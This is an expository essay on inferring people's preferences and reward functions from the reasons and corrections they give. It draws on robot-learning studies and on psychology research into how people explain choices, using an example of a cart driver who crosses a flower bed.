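*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea that people mention what matters to create extra training data. It builds on the common method of training a reward model on people's choices between two options. A choice between two mushrooms, for example, shows which one the person prefers but not why, so Peng and colleagues also ask which features decided it.

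Suppose the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions only colour. The program treats the other five as having made no difference. It swaps some or all of them between the two mushrooms and records the same verdict for each new pair, which gives up to 31 extra comparisons from one answer. It uses only the values these two mushrooms already have, because a feature that didn't matter in this choice may matter in others. For example, someone who ignores a small difference in weight may not ignore a large one.

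Peng and colleagues tested this on 36 people, in three groups of 12. The first group only chose between two mushrooms. The second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, saying which colour, smell and so on they preferred. The third did both and also described in words which features mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. The researchers supplied the reward functions and trained participants to calculate a mushroom's "tastiness" from them.

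Reward models trained on the fullest answers were the most accurate for a given number of comparisons. Peng and colleagues present the gain as learning curves, not as a single figure. The pragmatic assumption accounts for the lead over models trained on answers from people who compared features but wrote no descriptions, although the groups contained different people. The advantage was largest when few features counted, as one would expect. If only colour counts, the program can safely swap the other five features, but if all six count, a complete description leaves nothing to swap.

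People who wrote descriptions reported no significant increase in difficulty or frustration and did not take significantly longer than people who only chose. People who compared features without writing descriptions found the task harder and slower, even though they had less to do than those who wrote descriptions. With 12 people in each group, both results may well be due to chance.

The assumption about unmentioned features was close to true by design. People had no reason to mention weight and smell if their sheet gave those features no value, and they had been trained to count them if it gave them a value. Applied to the driver who says "I was in a hurry", the same rule would create a second comparison, in which the driver prefers a quick route that spares the flowers to a slow route that crushes them. Someone in a hurry would reasonably prefer this, but the invented comparison lowers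 the estimated weight on flowers by as much as the real crossing raises it, so the best estimate is exactly zero.

With the earlier figures for the flower bed, one crossing and its invented partner give a probability of 0.31 that the driver wanted the flowers crushed, 0.38 that the driver didn't care, and 0.31 that the driver disliked the damage but accepted it. This removes the absurd conclusion that the driver probably wanted to crush the flowers. But if the driver crosses ten times and gives the same explanation each time, the probability of indifference rises to 0.82, even though a driver who hated the damage every time could have given that same explanation.

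Asking that driver to compare the options feature by feature would show whether they merely tolerated crushing the flowers. Asked "Leaving the time aside, would you rather have the flowers crushed or intact?", the driver could answer "intact" despite having chosen the route that crushed them. Someone who chooses an option but would rather it lacked a certain feature is tolerating that feature. This question is more direct than asking for the reason, and it works even if the driver wouldn't have mentioned the flowers.

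### Naming a feature and asking for another demonstration

The robot in the work of Merker and colleagues also asks about particular features, but it wants another demonstration in reply.

Merker and colleagues first tried this in simulation. An artificial demonstrator carried a coffee cup ten times while ignoring one of four features: distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table or the angle of the cup. It then gave up to five more demonstrations in response to the robot's questions. Asking about the feature that had varied unusually widely worked better than asking about one at random, whichever of the four the demonstrator ignored, and nearly as well as knowing in advance which one to ask about. The method also did better when the demonstrator ignored two features, though the margin depended on the pair. When the demonstrator ignored height, the robot did fairly well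 from the start, because paths that suited the other three features often happened to stay low.

In a harder version, the scene also contained an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen that the demonstrator didn't care about. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removed features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task, and was instructed to remove any doubtful ones. This spares people pointless questions, but it also means the robot will never ask about an unusual preference, such as keeping the coffee well away from an heirloom bowl.

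Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking for new demonstrations:

- The robot simply asked the person to show it how to move the mug.
- The robot carried out the path it thought best, then asked for a demonstration.
- The robot said that it was uncertain about a named feature and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

Each participant tried all three approaches, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to a person and the distance to the laptop. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. They combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones, trained a reward function and measured how much the resulting behaviour improved on a normalised scale. The mean change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 when it gave no guidance and −0.016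 when people had watched it move. Only naming the feature helped on average, and the differences from the other two approaches were statistically significant but small on this scale.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the learner having information about which feature the new demonstrations addressed. After naming the laptop, the robot treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the laptop and the old ones as evidence mainly about everything else. When Merker and colleagues turned this weighting off, the same demonstrations changed the result by −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When they applied the weighting to all three ways of asking, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant.

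The robot's question therefore worked partly as a label for what the person was paying attention to. A demonstrator could supply the same label unprompted by saying "I was watching the laptop that time". This kind of stated reason would cover only what the person attended to, but the result suggests that it could be useful.

People overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their movements were consistent with this. The spread in the other features widened, in one case to more than three times its size without guidance. People who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. But on average, the new demonstrations kept only slightly further from the person and the laptop, partly because people interpreted the wording differently. On hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept as far away as they could, while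 others went closer to show a safe working distance. A sentence from each demonstrator would have made clear which they meant, but the experiment gave them no way to provide one.

Participants' ratings of mental and physical workload didn't differ significantly between the three approaches. Five participants preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to watch it first, and two preferred no guidance.

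The study also can't show that asking separates indifference from inattention, which was the original problem. Merker and colleagues told every participant to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people, and reminded them before each round. They did this to isolate the effect of directing people's attention, but it meant that nobody was indifferent to the laptop, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect indifference. As a next step, they suggest having the robot ask whether a feature matters before it requests demonstrations. That question would distinguish indifference from inattention directly, if people can answer it.

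### Correcting a robot's path

People often tell a machine what it is doing wrong instead of explaining their own behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses such corrections to revise a robot's list of features. If a robot is carrying coffee and someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics and drop an irrelevant feature, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much weight each feature gets.

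Twelve people tested it in simulation against two simpler systems. ALGAE only adds features, while the other system started with a long list of features and only removed them. Each person did five rounds with each system, and the objects on the table changed between rounds. In every round, they saw the robot's path next to the path it should have taken and typed a correction. The robot updated its reward function immediately, so they could see the result.

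People rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, avoiding unintended consequences and understanding what they meant. They also rated its understanding significantly higher than that of the system that only removed features. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward function by the end of the five rounds.

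The study used preferences that nearly everyone shares: keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to decide how far to broaden a correction and, according to the paper, this fails for personal or surprising preferences. For example, someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop because it contains an unfinished thesis might not care about the old phone beside it.

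A correction has a baseline, which a reason lacks. "Further from the laptop" means further than the robot has just gone, whereas "I was avoiding the laptop" doesn't specify how much distance is enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes a correction as implying that the corrected path scores at least as high as the robot's path from the same starting point. Each correction therefore limits what trade-offs the person could be making between features. FLEX uses corrections only as evidence of which features matter, not how much, so it ignores these limits and the strength of a phrase like "even further away".

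Physical corrections show the size of the change too, but they have side effects of their own. Suppose a machine is steering the delivery cart close to the flower bed and somebody pulls it half a metre away, which adds five seconds to the trip. A common rule for learning from such a push is

new weight = old weight + variance × change in the feature

where the variance reflects how uncertain the learner is about that weight. If the variance is 0.1 for both features, the weight on each metre of distance from the flowers rises by 0.05, and the weight on each second of travel rises by 0.5. The learner has mostly concluded that the person enjoys longer trips, when in fact the delay was a tolerated cost of the correction.

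A person's words can keep a robot from misreading which features a push was meant to correct. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a language model processes what the person says while pushing and marks the features the remark concerns. If the person says "Mind the flowers!", the system gives the weight on travel time a very small variance, so the push hardly changes it. The language model also estimates how the marked weights should change and gives a confidence level for each estimate, which matters when a remark is as vague as "Stay away!". In simulated driving and manipulation, *QuickLAP* reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone or with simpler ways of combining pushes and words.

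Abi Nader and colleagues' treatment of unmentioned features is safer than the penalty in Masked IRL, because it leaves their weights roughly unchanged instead of pushing them towards zero. If the machine already estimated that the person disliked delays, it would still do so after the person gave a reason that mentioned only flowers.

Silence about an effect means something different in a correction than in an explanation. Abi Nader and colleagues point out that someone who says "slow down near schools" is implicitly accepting the car's lane and route. The person can see what the machine is doing and could object. If they watch the cart flatten a flower bed and complain only that it is too slow, they evidently accept the damage in the circumstances, though they may still dislike it. A driver explaining yesterday's crossing may never have noticed the flowers, so not mentioning them doesn't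 show that the driver accepted the damage.

Spoken comparisons may also be quicker than choosing between whole paths. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) found that participants gave a 23.9% higher rating to learning from remarks about how a robot's movement should change than to learning from choices between pairs of movements. Learning from remarks was also 11.3% more time-efficient.

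Despite these advantages, a correction gives the learner little evidence of why the speaker acts as they do. It shows that one path is better than another, but the better path may include effects that the speaker wants, tolerates or hasn't noticed, and the learner still has to work out which are which.

### Preferences that came from the researchers

A researcher can score a learner's inferences about someone's preferences only if the researcher knows what those preferences are. Most of these studies met this condition by assigning preferences to the participants.

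| Study | People | Where the preferences came from | What the people's words were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, coloured shapes | 104 pairs, then 148 teachers | Point values visible to the teacher | The learner's play and the objects |
| Sumers and colleagues, mushrooms | 99 | Supplied values | What a tourist should pick |
| Peng and colleagues | 36 | Supplied reward functions | The speaker's own choice |
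| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Four stated objectives | Nothing: they answered with demonstrations |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 | A preset preference, with the right path on screen | The robot's path |

Peng and colleagues also tested their method on descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking. The preferences in that study were generated at random, so some were unrealistic. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Few travellers want a long stopover, but this person had presumably read the assigned numbers correctly.

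A teacher who can read from a sheet that pink squares are worth nine points doesn't have to work out their own preferences. The participants who corrected the coffee robot had even less to work out, because they could compare two paths on a screen and describe the difference. Errors in these studies come from misreading, careless wording, omissions and the learner's interpretation. A driver's own account of a crossing would be open to all of these errors, and the driver could also be mistaken about what they wanted.

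Most of the teachers' language was also about somebody else's behaviour. They judged a learner's choice of corner, advised tourists or complained about a robot. People may be good at commenting on others' behaviour but poor at explaining their own, or they may use the same guesswork for both. Only the participants in the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues explained a choice of their own, and they had made it by adding up numbers, so they could report which numbers they had used. A driver who swerved across a garden in two seconds may not have made any calculation they could report.

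## What people leave out of their reasons and how listeners fill the gaps

Even if the driver knows exactly why they crossed the flower bed and wants to be honest, they won't tell the learner everything. They might say "I was in a hurry" without mentioning that they also crossed because the ground was firm, nobody was standing in the way and they believed this route was quicker. Other people can often fill these gaps because they know roughly how speakers choose what to mention, and a learner could use the same knowledge.

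### Why this and not that

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". People answer by mentioning something that differs between what happened and the alternative they have in mind, and they leave out whatever the two have in common. He discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The cold and the seals are both part of the same true account of the accident, but the cold answers why the shuttle exploded on that launch and not an earlier one, while the seals answer what was wrong with the design.

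"I was in a hurry" explains why the driver crossed a garden today instead of going round as usual, but not why they chose this garden over the one next door. Being in a hurry was just as good a reason to cross either. A driver who chose this garden because of a grudge could still give that answer truthfully if they thought they were being asked why they crossed today.

A learner can avoid this problem by stating the contrast. Hilton describes research by Ann McGill in which people tended to explain their own choice of university subject by talking about the subject, and a roommate's choice by talking about the roommate. The difference shrank considerably when the question was about "you in particular". A learner might likewise ask, "Why did you in particular go across, when the other drivers go round?" However, this difference between explaining oneself and explaining others may be small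 to begin with. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) cites a meta-analysis of 173 studies in which the difference averaged close to zero.

### What the listener already knows

Hilton also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in a cooperative conversation try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. To be informative, a speaker has to tell listeners something they don't already know. Experiments by Slugoski and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, support this. Speakers explained an event by citing the necessary condition that the person asking didn't know about, and they gave different explanations to people who knew different things.

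A driver talking to a machine has to guess what information it has. A driver who thinks it has the delivery schedule may not bother to mention the hurry. More importantly, a driver who dislikes crushing flowers may not say so, assuming that any listener knows people dislike it. Indifference would then be more worth mentioning because it is unusual. In the earlier calculation, however, the indifferent driver was more likely to say only "I was in a hurry". If we swap the two drivers' probabilities, the longest detour the learner would take to spare the flowers rises from 4 seconds to 8. Eight seconds may be too long, though, because an indifferent driver might be embarrassed to admit indifference.

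People also leave out conditions that merely make an action possible. In a study that Hilton describes, Leddo, Abelson and Gross asked why John stopped at a restaurant to eat. People thought "John was hungry" more likely to be part of the explanation than "John had money in his pocket", although he would normally need both. In a later study by Hilton and Knott, people who already knew that John was hungry found the statement about money more informative and relevant than people who didn't. A learner that starts with "I know you were in a hurry" may therefore get the driver to mention a condition they would otherwise leave out.

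Leaving out a cause doesn't mean denying it. Hilton gives the example of a watch that breaks when a hammer hits it. When people learned that the hammer blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated the blow a less informative and less relevant explanation, but they didn't think it was less true.

Cheng and Novick (1991) offer a different account of why some conditions don't count as causes. In their model, a cause is a factor whose presence changes the probability of the effect, so a condition that never varies in the cases people have in mind can't be one. A driver who always uses the same cart therefore wouldn't mention its wheels, even if they were unusual and the listener knew little about them. A learner that takes over with a different cart would need to ask about the wheels.

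### The missing half of a reason

Malle and colleagues, like Davidson, treat a reason as a desire combined with a belief. People often state only one of these because it implies the other. If the driver says "the way round is slower", listeners supply the wish to arrive early. If the driver says "I wanted to save time", they supply the belief that going across is quicker. In both cases they assume the driver acted sensibly.

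Malle and colleagues point out that beliefs reveal more than desires do about how a person made a decision, including which options they rejected. But speakers often leave out "I thought", which makes a belief sound like a fact. A learner that hears a driver say "the way round is slower" might update its map of the town when it should only have recorded the driver's belief.

Some explanations don't contain a reason. Someone who says Kim didn't vote because she is lazy doesn't mean that Kim thought, "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote." Laziness is part of the background that led to whatever reasons she had. Similarly, "I'm an impatient person" or "everyone round here drives across" might explain how the driver came to cross, but a learner couldn't tell from either sentence which effects the driver wanted.

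The same words can also give the reason for one thing and the cause of another. In an example from Malle and colleagues, Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well in a test, and she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Wanting to do well was her reason for choosing to study, but it only caused her nervousness, which she didn't choose. "I was in a hurry" is ambiguous in the same way as an answer to "Why did you crush the flowers?" The driver may have seen the flowers and accepted the damage to save time, or may have been rushing and never looked.

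People also explain their own actions differently from how they explain other people's. Across six studies, Malle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation differ in how often people give reasons instead of background factors, cite beliefs instead of desires, and add phrases such as "I thought". They found initial evidence that wanting to make a good impression contributes to these differences. A learner that has studied only onlookers' explanations of driving may therefore misread drivers' own explanations.

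### Working backwards from the chosen cause

Listeners can learn something from which cause a speaker chooses to mention. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) gives the example of Suzy, who had to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knew one subject well and the other badly. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", it sounds as though anatomy was her weak subject.

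Kirfel and colleagues tested this kind of inference with animated scenes. In some scenes, two billiard balls rolled towards barriers, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through and sent a third ball through a gate. In other scenes, two employees entered an office, one of them against the boss's orders, and set off a motion detector. Some participants saw versions in which the outcome required both causes, while others saw versions in which either cause was enough.

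The 154 participants in the first experiment began by choosing which of the two causes explained the outcome. When both causes were necessary, 89% chose the unusual one (the unlikely ball or the disobedient employee), compared with only 32% when either cause was enough.

Participants then learned which cause a fictional participant called Ben had cited in a similar scene and judged whether it was the usual or the unusual one. On a scale where 100 meant "definitely unusual", their ratings averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either cause alone was enough.

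In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was unusual but not whether both were necessary. On a scale where 100 meant "definitely both", their ratings averaged 74 when Ben cited the unusual cause and 27 when he cited the usual one.

We can compare these answers with Bayes' rule. People in this experiment chose the unusual cause 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. If both arrangements are equally likely at first, and Ben cites the unusual cause, the probability that both were necessary is

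0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.73

which is very close to the average answer. If he cites the usual cause, the probability is

0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16

Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for this second figure, which is 1 minus the first, and conclude that people's answers match the rule in both cases. Measured against the correct figure, people learned less from hearing the usual cause than they could have. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) presents a formal model of a listener who reasons about which causes speakers prefer to cite, and the model reproduces the general pattern of inferences in both experiments.

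This kind of inference could help a learner recover what a driver took for granted. Suppose the driver crosses only when they are in a hurry and the owner is away. The learner knows that one of these conditions is unusual and the other is normal, but not which. If the driver says "I was in a hurry", and drivers choose causes as the participants in the first experiment did, the probability that the hurry was the unusual condition is 0.89. The learner should then go round on ordinary days. If the driver had instead said "the owner was away", which could be true of the same drive, the learner should conclude that the driver is usually in a hurry and that crossing is normal whenever the owner is out.

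Suppose that either a hurry or a grudge would have been enough to make the driver cross. In such cases, the participants cited the usual cause 68% of the time. A driver who is late every day but quarrelled with the owner only yesterday would therefore tend to mention being late, even with no wish to hide the quarrel.

These applications go well beyond the experiments, in which people explained why a ball went through a gate or an alarm went off, not their own actions. The participants had only two answers to choose from and had just given their own explanation before they interpreted Ben's. People also differ in how they choose which cause to cite. In the second experiment, 44 of 143 participants cited the unusual cause whether or not both causes were necessary. If the driver is one of these people, the learner can infer that the hurry was unusual but not that it was necessary.

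Kirfel and colleagues add that if everyone's preferences were reversed, listeners could make all the same inferences from the opposite choices. So a learner has to know a speaker's habits to work out what their choice of cause means, and can't rely on logic alone. Researchers could measure those habits by asking drivers to explain crossings whose conditions the researchers had arranged.

### The chairman who didn't care

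Listeners' judgments also depend on whether they think an effect is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, the vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he only wants to make as much profit as he can. In the other version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care about helping it. He starts the programme in both versions, and it harms or helps the environment as predicted.

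Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he intended neither effect, because he would have started the programme even if the same harm or benefit were going to happen anyway. If we take him at his word, his reward function gives the environment zero weight in both versions.

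Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who orders soldiers to the top of a hill. The lieutenant says he doesn't care what happens to them and only wants to take the hill. When the order sent the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When the order took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally. Many later studies have found the same asymmetry.

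Knobe suggests it comes from how people assign praise and blame. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. People who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. But the correlation doesn't show which judgment came first. People may have blamed the chairman more because they already thought he had acted intentionally.

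*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. One explanation of the second kind is that people realise the chairman wasn't trying to harm anything, but are reluctant to say "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Another possibility is that people see the harm as something the chairman knowingly accepted to get the profit, whereas the benefit involved no such trade-off.

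The wording may also contribute by changing how the chairman's "I don't care" comes across. In one version, the vice-president says the programme will increase profits "but" harm the environment, so the chairman is dismissing a warning. In the other, the vice-president says it will increase profits "and" help the environment, so the chairman is ignoring a bonus.

Whichever explanation is right, this is a problem for a learner trained on human judgments of intent. Suppose a driver says "I don't care about the flowers, I just want to be on time" before crossing each of two gardens. In one, the cart crushes the flowers. In the other, it presses scattered seeds into the soil and helps flowers grow. If people judge these cases as they judged the chairman, 82% will say the driver crushed the flowers intentionally, and 23% will say the driver helped flowers grow intentionally.

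A crude learner might treat these percentages as the probability that the effect was a goal and assume the driver was otherwise indifferent to it. If a goal is worth 2 units and 10 seconds are worth 1 unit, as in the earlier calculations, this learner would go up to 16 seconds out of its way to crush flowers but less than 5 seconds to plant them, although the driver wouldn't have spent any time on either.

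The people who supplied the judgments may have understood that the driver didn't care about the flowers and still used "intentionally" for harm that the driver knowingly caused. It would be better to ask them "Would the driver have been disappointed if the flowers had survived?", because that question is about what the driver wanted and leaves out whether the driver was to blame.

### Questions for the driver

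A driver who says only "I was in a hurry" has probably taken several things for granted. The table lists some likely ones, each with a question that would reveal it.

| What the driver may have taken for granted | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| Going across was quicker | "How long did you think the way round would take?" |
| The hurry was unusual | "Which way do you go when you have plenty of time?" |
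| The delivery was worth hurrying for | "What would have happened if you had been late?" |
| The owner wouldn't find out, or wouldn't object | "Would you have gone across with the owner watching?" |
| The ground was firm enough for the cart | "Would you have gone across after heavy rain?" |
| Anyone would know how the driver felt about the flowers | "Did you see the flowers, and would you rather have spared them?" |
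| Nothing more important than flowers was in the way | "What would have made you go round, even in that hurry?" |

The answers can change how the learner interprets the original reason. A driver who goes round when there is plenty of time may dislike crushing flowers or may just be afraid of the owner. If they would still have gone across with the owner watching, fear is a less likely explanation.

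Asking all seven questions after every drive would be tiresome, so the learner should choose the ones whose answers could affect its next delivery. If the next garden is paved, the question about rain can wait. The last question is particularly useful because the learner can ask it without first thinking of a possible obstacle. The driver might answer "a child, obviously", or mention a rose bush that the learner would have treated like any other plant.

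The learner should also avoid asking "Did you crush the flowers intentionally?" Knobe's participants were judging somebody else, but a driver could easily hear the question as an accusation and answer "no" to avoid blame. It would be better to say, "I know you were in a hurry. Would you have minded if the flowers had survived?"

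## Experiments in which people give reasons that did not drive their choice

Follow-up questions can recover what a driver left out, but only if the driver knows the answer. Davidson argued that people can be sincerely wrong about why they acted. Psychologists have produced such mistakes in experiments, usually by influencing what people choose and then asking them why they chose it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

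In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may have looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen more.

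In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later did a word association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising a related pair raised the average chance of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box". When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them, but their reports had little relation to the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

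The same figures limit how many of the students' reasons were wrong. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pair made the difference for only about half of the 20% who gave it. For the other half, "My mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation. The experiment shows that the group overlooked an influence, but it can't show which students did.

Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, objects that people may fail to mention a cause they are able to detect. Participants don't know what comparison the researchers will make. Each shopper saw one row of stockings, and only the researchers could see that, across shoppers, one end was favoured. Stafford adds that it may be reasonable to give and defend an implausible answer when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of several identical pairs you prefer.

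This better explains why people didn't mention position than why they flatly denied its influence. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. They also concede that a stimulus they manipulated may often have been only one of several necessary causes, so people could have been right to say that something else mattered more.

### What an onlooker would have said

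Nisbett and Wilson claim that when people explain a choice, they usually judge what would plausibly lead to such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering how they made it. They will therefore identify the real cause if it is noticeable and plausible, but not if it is something like an item's position on a table.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file about a female applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who hadn't read a file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.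 The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Participants' reports compared with onlookers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with the real influences |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the onlookers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups drew on shared ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. They propose counting a report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess.

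A learner could apply the same standard. A language model shown the cart crossing the flower bed will predict that the driver was in a hurry. If the driver sincerely says "I was in a hurry" but is only making the same guess, the answer adds no evidence about their attitude to the flowers, because they would be equally likely to say it whatever that attitude was.

The evidence for this view is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation compares averages for five facts. If those facts are treated as a sample, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to 0.9. Averages can also hide individuals who knew exactly what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have access to their mental processes.

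Agreement between subjects and onlookers is also ambiguous, since the two groups will agree if both are right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that this confounds the comparison. It also calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that their own results can't be separated from demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what they are expected to say.

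Nisbett and Wilson do accept, however, that people know more than onlookers about their own feelings and plans, including what they were attending to and whether they were pursuing a particular intention. A driver can draw on this knowledge to answer "Did you see the flowers?" or "Did you want them flat?" The question "Why did you go across?" is riskier because answering it requires knowing what caused the choice. The driver may correctly remember being anxious about the time but wrongly assume that this anxiety was why they crossed, when they cross just as often on mornings with time to spare.

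### Answers about what would have happened

The most useful statement in the flower-bed calculations was counterfactual: "I would have gone round if it took only 10 seconds longer." Two of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest caution about such statements.

In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact, and students whose versions left out passages predicted that those passages would have increased it too.

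In the other, 75 students read about an experiment with electric shocks and predicted how much shock they would take. Some read that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The phrase had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students who read it said it had influenced them, and those who hadn't read it were about as likely to say it would have.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. That would be an equally serious problem for a learner, because asking a driver "Would you have gone round if it took only 10 seconds longer?" suggests that a considerate person would say yes. Suppose half of all drivers would say yes whether or not it was true. After a driver says "I was in a hurry" and then answers yes, the probabilities become 0.06 for wanting the flowers crushed, 0.57 for indifference and 0.37 for dislike.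 The yes raises the longest detour the learner would take from 4 seconds to 6, rather than to 11.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to the driver's case. Anybody would find it hard to judge whether a paragraph would have made a story sadder, but a driver who regularly chooses between routes has some experience of what they do when the detour is short.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

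These experiments make it hard to identify any one person who gave a wrong reason. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that no experimental research programme has continued the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it is among the most cited in its field. They offer their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy.

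Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

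Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rose to at most 26% when swaps identified later were included, even those identified by participants who also picked out unswapped photographs. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick.

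Some of the reasons could only apply to the swapped photograph. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might receive the photograph of a dark-haired woman and say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons could only come from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they chose her because she smiled. A reason such as "she has a nice face" could apply to either photograph.

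Johansson and colleagues found no difference between explanations of swapped and real choices in length, detail, emotion or confidence. This suggests that a learner would struggle to spot invented reasons by how people deliver them. Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility, as a radical reading, that people invent their reasons for real choices too. The result doesn't establish this, because they had no way to tell which reasons for real choices were true and which were invented.

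Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which extends the method to financial choices, reports that many people miss such changes even when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social effects.

Participants may still have understood the question differently from the researchers. Someone holding a photograph who trusts the experimenter could take "Why did you choose her?" to mean "What is attractive about her?" and describe the face in front of them. They would be answering a sensible question, even though its premise that they had chosen her was false.

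A learner could make the same mistake by mixing up two recordings and asking a driver who went across the flowers why they went round them. If the driver replies "I didn't want to crush the flowers", the learner will record that the driver dislikes crushing flowers, which the driver's actual choice doesn't support. It would be safer to show the right recording and ask the driver to confirm what they did before asking why.

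### Respectable reasons

When a shopper picks the stockings on the right, the stockings' position influences the choice but isn't the shopper's goal. A learner has a bigger problem when the stated reason hides what the person was trying to bring about.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions. Participants let a candidate's gender or race influence their decision, then justified it by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this allowed participants to seem unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

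Suppose an employer has to choose between a man with more experience and a woman with better exam results. He picks the man and says experience matters most. The next week, he has to choose between a man with better results and a woman with more experience. He picks the man again and says results matter most. Each explanation fits its own decision, and a learner that heard only one would have no reason to doubt it.

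If the learner believed both explanations and ignored everything the employer left out, it would conclude that experience and results matter and gender doesn't. It couldn't predict whom the employer would choose from another pair of candidates like these, although he would pick the man every time. It would treat hiring a man, which was his goal, as a side effect he didn't care about, and it would mistake his excuses about experience and results for goals.

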